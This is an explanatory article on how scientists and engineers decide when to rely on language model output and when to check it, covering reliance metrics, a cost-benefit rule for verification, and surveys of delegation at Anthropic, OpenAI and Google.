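# How scientists and engineers decide when to trust language models and when to check them

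## What does it mean to rely on a language model to the right degree?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write more of it, including code, mathematical derivations and research summaries. Scientists and engineers now use these models for much of their daily work. They ask for a script that cleans a data set, a bound on an error term or an explanation of an unfamiliar method, and then decide whether to trust the answer or check it. The answer is often right, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that wrong answers often come in the same fluent, confident language, which makes the errors hard to detect.

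Reliance means using a model's answer, for example by running a script it wrote or putting a bound it derived into a paper. Reliance is calibrated, or appropriate, when people use the model's output where it is right and reject or correct it where it is wrong. The idea comes from earlier research on autopilots, alarms and industrial control. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace it to the 1980s, when computer-based decision aids spread and early studies found that people followed their advice even when it was clearly incorrect or irrelevant.

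### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Much of the vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who reviewed how people work with automation of all kinds. They defined "misuse" as overreliance, which leads people to monitor a system poorly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that would have helped, which they said false alarms commonly cause. For example, if a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and the alarm sounds wrongly in one hour out of a hundred, operators hear about ten false alarms for every true one and soon stop listening. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how well people can then do the rest of it.

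In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See examined the attitudes behind misuse and disuse, especially trust. They described pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take over even as their Airbus A320 was crashing, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills instead rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

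Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but it doesn't determine whether they do. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the reverse case of a judge who distrusts a program that predicts reoffending but still bases a sentence on it, for lack of an alternative or to pass on the responsibility. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the reliance that participants reported on a questionnaire correlated only moderately with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425, or about 18% of the variation). A survey that asks engineers whether they trust a model is therefore weak evidence of what they do with its code.

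Lee and See called trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They added that trust should be specific to particular functions and should change when the system's performance changes. Specificity matters a great deal for a general-purpose model. A chemist who knows that a model is reliable for plotting code but unreliable for reaction yields can treat the two differently. A colleague with only an overall impression of the model, even one that is accurate on average, will trust it too much on yields or too little on plots.

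For a single answer, overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting or redoing a correct one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. Automation bias is only one cause of overreliance, since a physicist may also accept a wrong derivation after a careful check that missed the error.

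### Measuring reliance with a first and a final answer

The obvious way to measure reliance is to count how often people's answers match the AI's. The trouble is that they may have reached the same answer on their own. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore borrowed a design from research on human advice. The participant answers alone, then sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. They set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agree at the outset, since nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The disagreements yield two rates:

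- The switching rate, which Schemmer and colleagues call relative AI reliance, covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- The holding rate, or relative self-reliance, covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person holds firm.

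Both run from 0 to 100%, and a perfectly calibrated person scores 100% on each. Suppose an engineer answers 200 questions this way.

| Engineer's first answer | AI's answer | Questions | What the engineer does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | Keeps her answer | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches on 30, keeps her own on 10 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Holds firm on 12, switches on 8 | 12 |
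| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Stays wrong | 0 |

Her switching rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and her holding rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. She ends with 172 right answers, or 86%. Alone she would have had 150 (75%), and the AI alone 170 (85%). With perfect reliance she would have switched on all 40 and held on all 20, for 190 right answers, or 95%. She would still have missed the last ten questions, because neither she nor the AI had the right answer.

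The nine points between 86% and 95% come from opposite mistakes by the same person. On ten questions she kept a wrong answer although the AI had the right one, which is underreliance. On eight she gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which is overreliance. Advice to trust the AI more would reduce the ten and probably add to the eight. If she followed the AI every time, her switching rate would rise to 100%, her holding rate would fall to zero, and she would score 85%. In general her final accuracy is

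(130 + 40 × switching rate + 20 × holding rate) / 200,

so with these numbers a point of switching is worth two points of holding. The weights depend on how good she and the AI are, and a stronger model would shift them further toward switching.

Coarser measures would make her reliance on the AI look better than it was. On the 170 questions where the AI was right, her final answer was right 160 times, or 94%, but she had answered 130 of those correctly before she saw any advice. Researchers have not settled on one method. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used overall counts of this kind and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach.

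Schemmer and colleagues measured the two rates on a task far from engineering. A control group of 100 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier of a type much older than language models. The switching rate was 30% and the holding rate 72%, so these people mostly underrelied. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. The study's design may partly explain these results. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them, and they gave participants no figure for its performance.

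Such participants are typical. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and that seven simulated the AI. A companion review by Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, argues more broadly that the research largely overlooks realistic decisions. Rates for working professionals are scarcer and come mostly from medicine.

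### Bad luck and bad judgement

By the definition above, anyone who accepts a wrong answer has overrelied, even if accepting it was sensible. Fok and Weld (2023) object to this in *In Search of Verifiability*. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is sensible when the person is unsure of the answer, but under the usual definition the person has overrelied the one time in 100,000 that the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld call reliance judged this way outcome-graded reliance. They would rather judge the strategy, calling reliance appropriate when people follow the AI in cases where they have reason to expect it to do better than they would.

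Someone who knows only an AI's track record can only choose between always following it and always ignoring it. To do better, they have to recognise the kind of case in which the AI goes wrong, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in a snowy landscape. Schemmer and colleagues add that this works only if the errors have a pattern. If errors are random, the best anyone can do is follow either the person or the AI, whichever is right more often.

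The engineer had some ability to tell the AI's good advice from bad. If she had been unable to detect any pattern in its errors, she would have had no way to reach 95%, and her best policy would have been to always follow the AI. She overruled it on 22 of the 60 disagreements and was right on 12 of those, or 55%, where overruling at random would have been right a third of the time. This made her one percentage point more accurate than she would have been by always following the AI. Despite her 18 mistakes of reliance, that gain is enough to meet the threshold set by Schemmer and colleagues, under which reliance counts as appropriate once the combined performance beats both the person's and the AI's.

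Accuracy also weights every mistake equally, though few engineers would. Wrongly accepting a stress calculation may lead to a cracked part, while wrongly rejecting one may lead to an afternoon of rework. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores decisions by their payoff and compares that with the payoff a rational decision-maker would have achieved, so the measure can count some mistakes as worse than others.

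Grading people's strategy is fairer than grading their outcomes when the aim is to assess how well they work. But grading strategy requires an estimate of how good the model is at the task, and that estimate is rough at best for a model that people use on thousands of different tasks. Outcomes are easier to count, at least where each question has a known answer.

### When the output is a program, a derivation or a report

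The two rates apply only when a person makes a first attempt and then chooses between two answers, one of them right. Much of the work that scientists and engineers give to language models does not meet these conditions. An engineer who asks for a 300-line simulation has usually not written her own version, so she has no first answer to switch from. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) argues that generative tools "dissolve the conditions this machinery presupposes", because the work goes back and forth and the person and the tool produce the text together. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had studied the measures mostly on accept-or-reject tasks with a fixed correct answer.

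People often accept only part of an output. A mathematician may keep nine steps of a ten-step derivation and repair the tenth. When the output is a single number, partial acceptance can be measured by the weight of advice, which Eckhardt and colleagues give as (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate). If an engineer first estimates a load at 40 kilonewtons, the model's estimate is 60 and she settles on 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A derivation has no such scale. Ibrahim and colleagues propose recording acceptance component by component, which is an improvement, but a single false step can make the result false even when the other nine are sound.

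Edits are similarly hard to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring them by edit distance, roughly the number of changes that turn one text into another, adjusted for length. This is easy to compute from logs and shows how much of the model's text the user kept, but it is a weaker guide to whether the user was right to keep it. An engineer who renames every variable in a program makes hundreds of changes and may still leave its one error in place, when changing a single minus sign could have corrected the result.

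People start relying on a language model when they decide to use it, before there is any output to judge. Ibrahim and colleagues count inappropriate delegation as overreliance, along with accepting wrong answers. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, most respondents seemed careful about accepting output, since they rejected deploying generated code without review. But they increasingly relied on language models as their main source of information, when documentation, colleagues or their own experience might have served better. Usage records alone cannot show whether this was a mistake. Irlenbusch (2026) argues in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, that inferring calibration from use, acceptance or delegation also requires evidence of how well the system performs.

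For open-ended work, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by what the person achieved rather than by the output. Overreliance then means relying on the model and missing the goal, and underreliance means working without the model and missing a goal that could only have been reached with it. This definition fits a program or a report better than the two rates do, but it brings back the problem of luck. It can also take a long time to apply, since a fault in a simulation may surface only when someone builds the simulated part.

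Measures that record only whether people accept a model's advice leave out checking, which is their most serious omission for technical work. People who judge hotel reviews can only weigh the advice against their own impression, but an engineer can run the program on a case with a known solution, and a mathematician can put numbers into the formula. Fok and Weld call determining whether an answer is correct verification, and it can be anything from a glance to a formal proof. Suppose that two engineers accept the same correct program, one after an hour of tests and the other without reading it. A measure of acceptance scores them the same, although only the first would have had much chance of catching an error. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore want studies to track verification separately, and to plant errors so that researchers can compare how often people rely on outputs with how often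 the outputs are right. They warn that heavy reliance with little verification may signal overreliance even when the traditional measures look fine. Someone who can check an answer has an option besides switching to it or keeping their own, and has to decide which outputs are worth checking.

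## When is checking worth what it costs?

A check takes time whether or not it finds anything, so it pays only if it prevents more trouble than it causes. Five quantities decide this:

- p, the chance that the model's output contains an error
- d, the chance that the check finds the error if there is one
- L, the loss if the error slips through
- r, the cost of repairing an error that the check has found
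- c, the cost of the check itself

Someone who uses the output unchecked faces an expected loss of p × L. Someone who checks first always pays c. They also pay r if the check finds an error, which has probability p × d, and they still lose L if the check misses one, which has probability p × (1 − d). Subtracting the cost of checking from the cost of not checking leaves p × d × (L − r) − c, so checking pays when

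p × d × (L − r) > c.

The loss and the costs have to be in the same unit, such as hours or money. Some checks also flag correct output as wrong, and c should include the time people spend on these false alarms.

### A plot, a throwaway script and a design load

Suppose an engineer asks a model for a script to plot test data, and one in ten such scripts has an error. By looking at the plot for a minute, she can catch nine in ten of these errors, and each one she catches saves her 20 minutes. Checking therefore saves an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8 minutes, which is more than the minute it takes, so she should check.

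She then asks for a few lines of code to rename files that she will delete tomorrow. Reading the code would take five minutes and catch half the errors, and she would lose ten minutes to each error she missed. If one such script in ten is wrong, reading the code would save her half a minute on average, so she should skip it. Even if every script were wrong, reading would save only as much time as it took.

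Her last request is for a design load, the force that a bracket must withstand. The model gets only 2% of these wrong, but an error she misses takes 500 hours longer to fix than one she catches early, because the company has to redesign and remake the part. A three-hour check that finds 80% of errors saves an average of eight hours of repair work.

| Output | p | d | L − r | Value of the check | c | Worth checking? | Break-even p |
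|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting script | 10% | 90% | 20 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 1 minute | Yes | 5.6% |
| Throwaway code | 10% | 50% | 10 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 5 minutes | No | 100% |
| Design load | 2% | 80% | 500 hours | 8 hours | 3 hours | Yes | 0.75% |

The same arithmetic shows when to stop checking. After the load has passed its check, the chance that it is still wrong is about 0.4%. Another three-hour check would save only about 1.6 hours on average, even if it caught 80% of the errors that the first one missed. A second check would be worthwhile if L − r were above roughly 920 hours, as it would be for a bracket whose failure could injure someone.

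### What happens when the guess about p is wrong

The last column of the table gives the error rate at which each check saves as much time as it takes. If the engineer believes that the model gets 0.5% of design loads wrong, she will expect the check to save two hours, less than it takes, and skip it. If the true rate is 2%, she loses five hours on average each time she skips it. A similar misjudgement about plotting scripts would lose her about a minute.

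Her own experience is a poor guide to such a low error rate. If the true rate is 2% and her check finds 80% of errors, she has a 45% chance of finding nothing wrong in 50 loads. She would need about 500 clean checks in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below the break-even point of 0.75%. Those checks would take 1,500 hours, and by then she would probably be using a newer model with a different error rate. If she never checks, she learns nothing about p until an error does some damage. So when L is large, it is safer to keep checking than to rely on a good record.

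### When delegating pays

Checking is only part of the cost of delegation. Let a be the time it takes to prompt the model, w the time the engineer would need to do the job herself, and q the chance that she would leave an error in it. Delegating pays when

a + c + p × d × r + p × (1 − d) × L < w + q × L.

For the design load, suppose that prompting takes half an hour and a repair takes four hours, so that L is 504 hours. The check adds three hours, expected repairs add about four minutes and undetected errors add an expected two hours, for a total of about 5.6 hours. If she could calculate the load herself in four hours, but 1% of her calculations contained an error that nobody caught, the expected total would be about nine hours. She should calculate the load herself only if she would make such an error in fewer than about three loads in a thousand.

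### Why some answers are easier to check than to produce

Delegation saves the most time on tasks where checking the result takes a small fraction of the work of producing it. Fok and Weld compare such tasks to a well-known class of problems in computer science, which includes coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every large network, but anyone can check a finished coloring by looking at each link once. Similarly, an equation that takes a day to solve may take a minute to check by putting the solution back into it.

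When checking takes almost no effort, even an unreliable model is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels images correctly only 10% of the time, used by people who can tell at once whether a label is right. They keep its correct labels and label the rest themselves. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82%, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%.

For many yes-or-no questions, only one answer is easy to check. A valid coloring proves that the network has one, but a faulty coloring doesn't prove that it has none. Claims that something is the best are also harder to check than claims that it works. An engineer can confirm that a proposed truss carries its loads without learning whether a lighter one would too. It is also hard to confirm that nobody has published a result before, though a single earlier paper would refute the claim.

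Checking also takes knowledge. Psychologists who study group problem-solving call an answer demonstrable if, among other conditions, the members who couldn't find it know enough to recognize that it is right. A reader who cannot follow the algebra cannot check a solution by putting it back into the equation.

### Sorting tasks by how their errors come to light

Some errors are obvious in the output. If a program crashes or a plot has no data on it, the user will notice, so the check takes almost no effort. But a smooth curve through wrongly filtered data looks as good as the correct one. The probability d that a glance catches the error is high for the first kind and close to zero for the second.

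Other tasks have results that are easy to check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, puts most code in this group, because a computer can typically check whether it is correct. Formal proofs belong here too, since a program can check every step of a proof that a model writes in a language such as Lean. A person still has to make sure that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted, just as a programmer has to make sure that the tests cover the cases that matter.

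Many tasks have no such shortcut, and a full check means doing the work again. To find out whether a summary of forty papers leaves out an important result, someone has to read the papers. Then c is about as large as w, and a full check uses up all the time that delegation saved. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on Google DeepMind's research agent Co-Scientist, says in the essay that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. Checking a sample takes less work. If a model has copied 200 values from those papers and 5% of them are wrong, redoing 20 at random gives about two chances in three of finding at least one error, but a sample will probably miss a single invented claim.

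Finally, some answers can be checked only by running an experiment or waiting. A chemist has to make a new catalyst to measure it, and cell cultures take time to grow. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He chose two candidates based on decades of expertise, and the company's Co-Scientist system proposed three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his worked and two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to show which is the better judge, and the company chose the example to illustrate its own product. But Peltz could not have found out which drugs worked by reading Co-Scientist's reasons more carefully. When an outcome depends partly on chance, even knowing it does little to show whether the prediction was sound, as Fok and Weld note of predictions that a prisoner will reoffend.

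One job can call for several kinds of check. In a simulation of wind on a bridge, an engineer can easily notice a crash and can test the solver on a case with a known solution. These checks take little effort, but they don't show whether the prediction is right. A colleague may have to repeat the analysis to judge the settings, and only measurements on a real bridge show whether the simulated wind behaves like real wind.

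### Do people respond to the cost of checking?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh the effort of checking in this way. Earlier experiments had mostly found that people accept an AI's wrong answers at least as often when the AI explains its answers. Some researchers blamed biases in human thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check them.

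In five studies, 731 people recruited online tried to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

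When no path was shown, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that it would help on the medium ones. On the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the path was highlighted. The researchers then wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right"), which is much harder to follow, and people accepted more wrong suggestions than they did with the highlighted path. In a small exploratory group of 15 people, the part of the path beyond the wall was shown in blue, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion.

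People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when more money was at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 participants a bonus for each correct maze, one cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

These results fit the rule, since people checked more when c fell or L rose. They don't show that people judge p well, because the AI's accuracy stayed the same. The participants also weren't experts, and an explanation that shows a path crossing a wall is far more helpful than most.

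Fok and Weld looked for the same pattern in a wider set of experiments. They listed 29 tasks on which researchers had tested explanations, and noted whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. On 24 tasks they did not, usually because they showed only which features of the input had influenced the AI. On 21 of these, the person and the AI together did no better than the more accurate of the two alone. On the other three the pair did better, but it also did so without the explanations. On the remaining five tasks the explanations did let people verify the answers, and the pair did better than either the person or the AI alone.

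The count is striking, but Fok and Weld classified explanations from studies whose results had already come out, so hindsight may have influenced their classifications. The five successes also include the maze experiment. Still, the difference they describe is clear in their examples. A reader can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from a sentence in a trusted source. Highlighted words of praise in a film review don't establish that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

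### How much time scientists spend on checking

In September 2026, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues reported in *AI in Science* on a survey of working scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scientists said AI saved them an average of just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. That average covers only the respondents who reported a net saving, as Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out.

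Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist who co-led the study, says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the share was highest in health and the life sciences, where checking can mean laboratory work.

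All of these figures are the scientists' own estimates, and Google sells the kind of tool that the survey covered. Hall notes that the 637 scientists, from the United States and the United Kingdom, were recruited through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent users of AI. The survey also measured the time spent checking but not the benefit. An hour a week may be too much for a scientist who mostly makes plots and far too little for one who calculates doses. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of ChatGPT use based on chat records, found that scientists followed up more often on requests that needed greater expertise, which suggests that they may check selectively.

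Hypotheses pile up when checking them requires an experiment. Hall reports that 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. A longer backlog isn't necessarily progress. Codreanu told Gamble that the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

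A laboratory that can run ten experiments a month cannot test every idea worth checking under the rule. Each test takes the place of another, so c has to include what the laboratory would have learned from the experiment it didn't run. Two hypotheses that look equally promising may then deserve different treatment, because one takes an afternoon at the bench to test and the other takes a year of animal trials.

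## Which tasks do experts hand over?

Few people estimate p, d and L before they ask a model for help. One of the closest studies of how experts decide is *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published by the company that makes the Claude models. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analyzed 200,000 records of staff sessions with Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands by itself between a person's instructions. The strongest models available at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

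Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Otherwise, they generally went back and forth with the model and checked its output. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to include light oversight, so the share of work they could leave entirely unchecked may have been even lower.

These respondents work for the company that sells Claude, and they didn't answer anonymously. About half responded to an open invitation, which probably attracted people with strong views on the tool. These biases would tend to make Claude look more useful than it was, so the low figure for full delegation is more believable than the high figure for use.

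### What Anthropic's staff gave to Claude and what they kept

Most of the reasons staff gave in interviews fit the rule for delegating. They liked to delegate work they could easily check. One praised Claude for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", that is, where c is small compared with w. They handed over self-contained parts of a project, and code they would soon throw away, where an error would do little damage. They also delegated jobs they knew little about, as long as the jobs seemed simple. An engineer who rarely uses Git, a program that tracks changes to code, may take an hour to do what a regular user does in a minute and may still get it wrong, so both w and q are high for her.

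Explaining a task to Claude also takes time, sometimes too much to make handing it over worthwhile. One person rarely asked Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes by hand. Another knew a lot about how the team's code worked and found it quicker to do the work alone than to put that knowledge in the prompt.

Boredom isn't part of the rule, but the staff were more likely to use Claude for tasks they didn't look forward to. They said that on average 44% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. A dull task isn't necessarily safe to delegate. Copying measurements from old papers into a table is dull, but a wrong value can stay in the table for years. Someone who hands over such a task out of boredom may also be slow to check the result.

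Staff kept high-level thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowing the organization. No quick test can show whether a design is right, and a bad one may waste months of work.

They also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. This included interactive charts that were nice to have but not worth building by hand. The alternative to Claude's version is then no chart at all, so w is not part of the comparison. Delegating makes sense if the chart's value exceeds the effort of prompting and checking plus any harm a wrong chart might do.

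It is harder to tell whether these choices were good. Most people reported saving time, but some spent considerably more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug and clean up its code. Anthropic suggests that those who saved time may have been the ones who picked tasks they could check quickly. It also points to an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. METR linked the developers' disappointing results to working on large, complex projects they already knew well. Anthropic's staff tended to keep that kind of work for themselves, which suggests that they had learned something about where the model helps. Still, the reasons people gave in interviews may not be the ones they acted on.

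### From simple tasks to harder ones

Many of the staff began with simple questions and delegated harder work as their trust grew. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes, then for mostly familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute. By then the engineer trusted the app to have considered all the options.

This is a natural way to build trust, but early successes may be weak evidence of how a model will do on later tasks. Writing 50 short database queries without a mistake shows that a model can write short queries. Its error rate on a new data pipeline could be much higher, and the errors could be harder to see. Trust that is specific, in Lee and See's sense, would have to be built again for each kind of task.

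Anthropic's staff handed over harder work as 2025 went on. Anthropic had each session rated for difficulty from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (weeks or months of expert work), and the average rose from 3.2 in February to 3.8 in August. The longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input grew from about 10 to 21 per session, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of sessions spent building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share spent designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10%, though these shares don't show how much of each kind of work people delegated. Many interviewees said they did the planning themselves, but several of them expected to keep changing which tasks they delegated as the models improved.

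A 2026 analysis by Anthropic found that Claude Code users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. In a survey of Claude users, Anthropic (2026) found that the people who automated the most expected AI to take on more of their tasks within a year. OpenAI studied researchers who used ChatGPT in June and July 2026 and found that nearly 7% of requests from the heaviest users in each field were for tasks of four hours or more, compared with 3.5% for their peers. Heavy use may not explain the larger requests, since people with large jobs to hand over have more reason to use the tool.

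The 0–20% figure therefore describes one workplace using models that are now several generations old, and a survey today would probably give a higher figure. The reasons behind it should change more slowly. A better model has a lower p, which makes more tasks worth delegating, but design decisions remain as hard to check.

### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

Scientists outside AI companies write less code and hand over a different mix of work. The OpenAI study by Liao and colleagues covered 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a plan that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. A program sorted more than half a million of their messages by research activity. On average, reading and learning made up 28% of a scientist's messages, and writing and communication made up 27%, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese report on the study.

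This only partly fits the preference for easily checked work. Scientists can judge a draft of their own paper fairly easily, because they know what they meant to say. When they use a model to help with reading, they can check an explanation of a statistical method against a textbook, but not a summary of papers they had no time to read. The reading category probably contains both kinds of request, and the shares don't separate them.

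Scientists also used ChatGPT to think about what to study. 智东西 reports that 68% of them sent at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. They asked for improvements to an existing idea in about 36% of these messages, brought a specific problem to work on in about 35%, and asked ChatGPT to come up with the research question in 23%. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often let AI propose topics when they were exploring a field, but usually supplied the question themselves once they had settled on something specific.

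A bad suggestion does little harm at this stage, since a scientist can read ten ideas and drop nine. But Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, worries that research will crowd into the same popular topics, as 许 (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. Scientists wouldn't notice this by checking their own lists of ideas, because each idea could be good.

Once the scientists had moved on to carrying out research, they followed up on about a third of their requests, asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. They did so more often when a request needed greater expertise, even within the same type of task. They may have been checking selectively, but the same pattern would appear if ChatGPT's first answers to difficult requests were worse and needed more repair. They may also have checked answers to the other two-thirds of requests without sending another message, as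 a chemist might after finding that a calculated boiling point matches the handbook value.

Liao and colleagues also surveyed 251 of the scientists. Xu reports that about 45% said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of AI. The rest may have found checking easy or done little of it. The same scientists estimated that AI let them finish research tasks almost twice as fast. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such estimates because, he says, people are poor judges of their own productivity, especially AI enthusiasts. All of the scientists had signed up for an AI plan, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented.

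### Do scientists use models where the models do well?

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had published a different picture. According to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), its January report found that scientists and engineers used ChatGPT mostly for writing and communication and least of all for analysis and calculation. Anthropic's figures put analysis at the top. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), published in November, covers about 207,000 research sessions. They date from August and September 2026 and come from personal accounts, according to a detailed Korean summary by 박 (2026), *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*. Anthropic's researchers compared the share of sessions that went to each activity with the share of research time that scientists spend on it:

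| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude chat and Cowork sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

The tasks scientists bring to the two Claude products differ about as much as the tasks they bring to Claude and ChatGPT. People open Claude Code to write and run programs, so its records contain a lot of data analysis. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions. A ranking of the tasks scientists delegate therefore depends partly on what the product is for and partly on how its maker defines the categories.

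Drafting a manuscript was the most common single task in both products. Writing's share of chat sessions is twice its share of research time, but this doesn't mean that scientists have handed over most of their writing, because a session counts once whether it fixes one sentence or produces a whole draft.

Anthropic also asked whether people use Claude for the tasks AI can do well. It scored 7,262 research tasks by how well AI could in theory do them. The highest-scoring fifth got two to four times as much use as its share of research time would suggest, and the lowest fifth got almost none. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that scientists use AI most "where the model already performs well", and less on the problems they find hardest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) adds that the scientists Anthropic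 surveyed ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

If scientists used Claude most for the tasks it does best, that would be a good sign that their reliance on it is calibrated. The evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. A language model produced the capability scores by judging the tasks, and nobody measured how often Claude gets them right. Most of the lowest-scoring tasks are physical, such as preparing samples, and no one needs good judgement to avoid giving those to a chatbot. Capability also tends to go together with ease of checking, because developers train models partly by scoring many attempts at a task, which works best when answers are easy to score. Scientists who chose tasks only because they could check the results would therefore use Claude for much the same ones.

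The classifier that sorts the sessions also makes errors. 박 reports that Anthropic tested it on 5,000 artificial conversations with known labels. It found the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time, or 64% when the label's own wording did not appear in the conversation. When the researchers kept only the sessions it had labeled with high confidence, their main correlations changed by no more than 0.04. This suggests that random mistakes had little effect on the results, but it is weaker evidence against a shared bias, because language models labeled the sessions, scored the tasks and helped build the list of tasks with its estimates of research time. If some kinds of task are more familiar to these models, they might both assign more sessions to those tasks and rate them as easier for AI.

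Scientists also hand some work to specialized AI models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins. In Google's survey, Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists used these models about as much as they used coding assistants. The scientists used language models for analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialized models for predictions and simulations in their own field.

Others begin with the model and look for problems that suit it. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), a guest post on Anthropic's site, the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes how he began letting Claude find problems that matched its strengths. This produced a toolkit for exact calculations, which Claude then connected to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were correct but of little scientific interest until experts in those fields steered the work toward questions they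 cared about. Choosing problems this way should reduce errors, but the results may not interest scientists. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists reported a tendency toward safer questions.

### Consequential work

Anthropic's staff preferred to delegate low-stakes work, and earlier research had suggested that people in general do the same. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic allowed three outside groups to study its usage data. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), one of them, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affected other people or were hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. This seems to contradict the preference for delegating low-stakes work.

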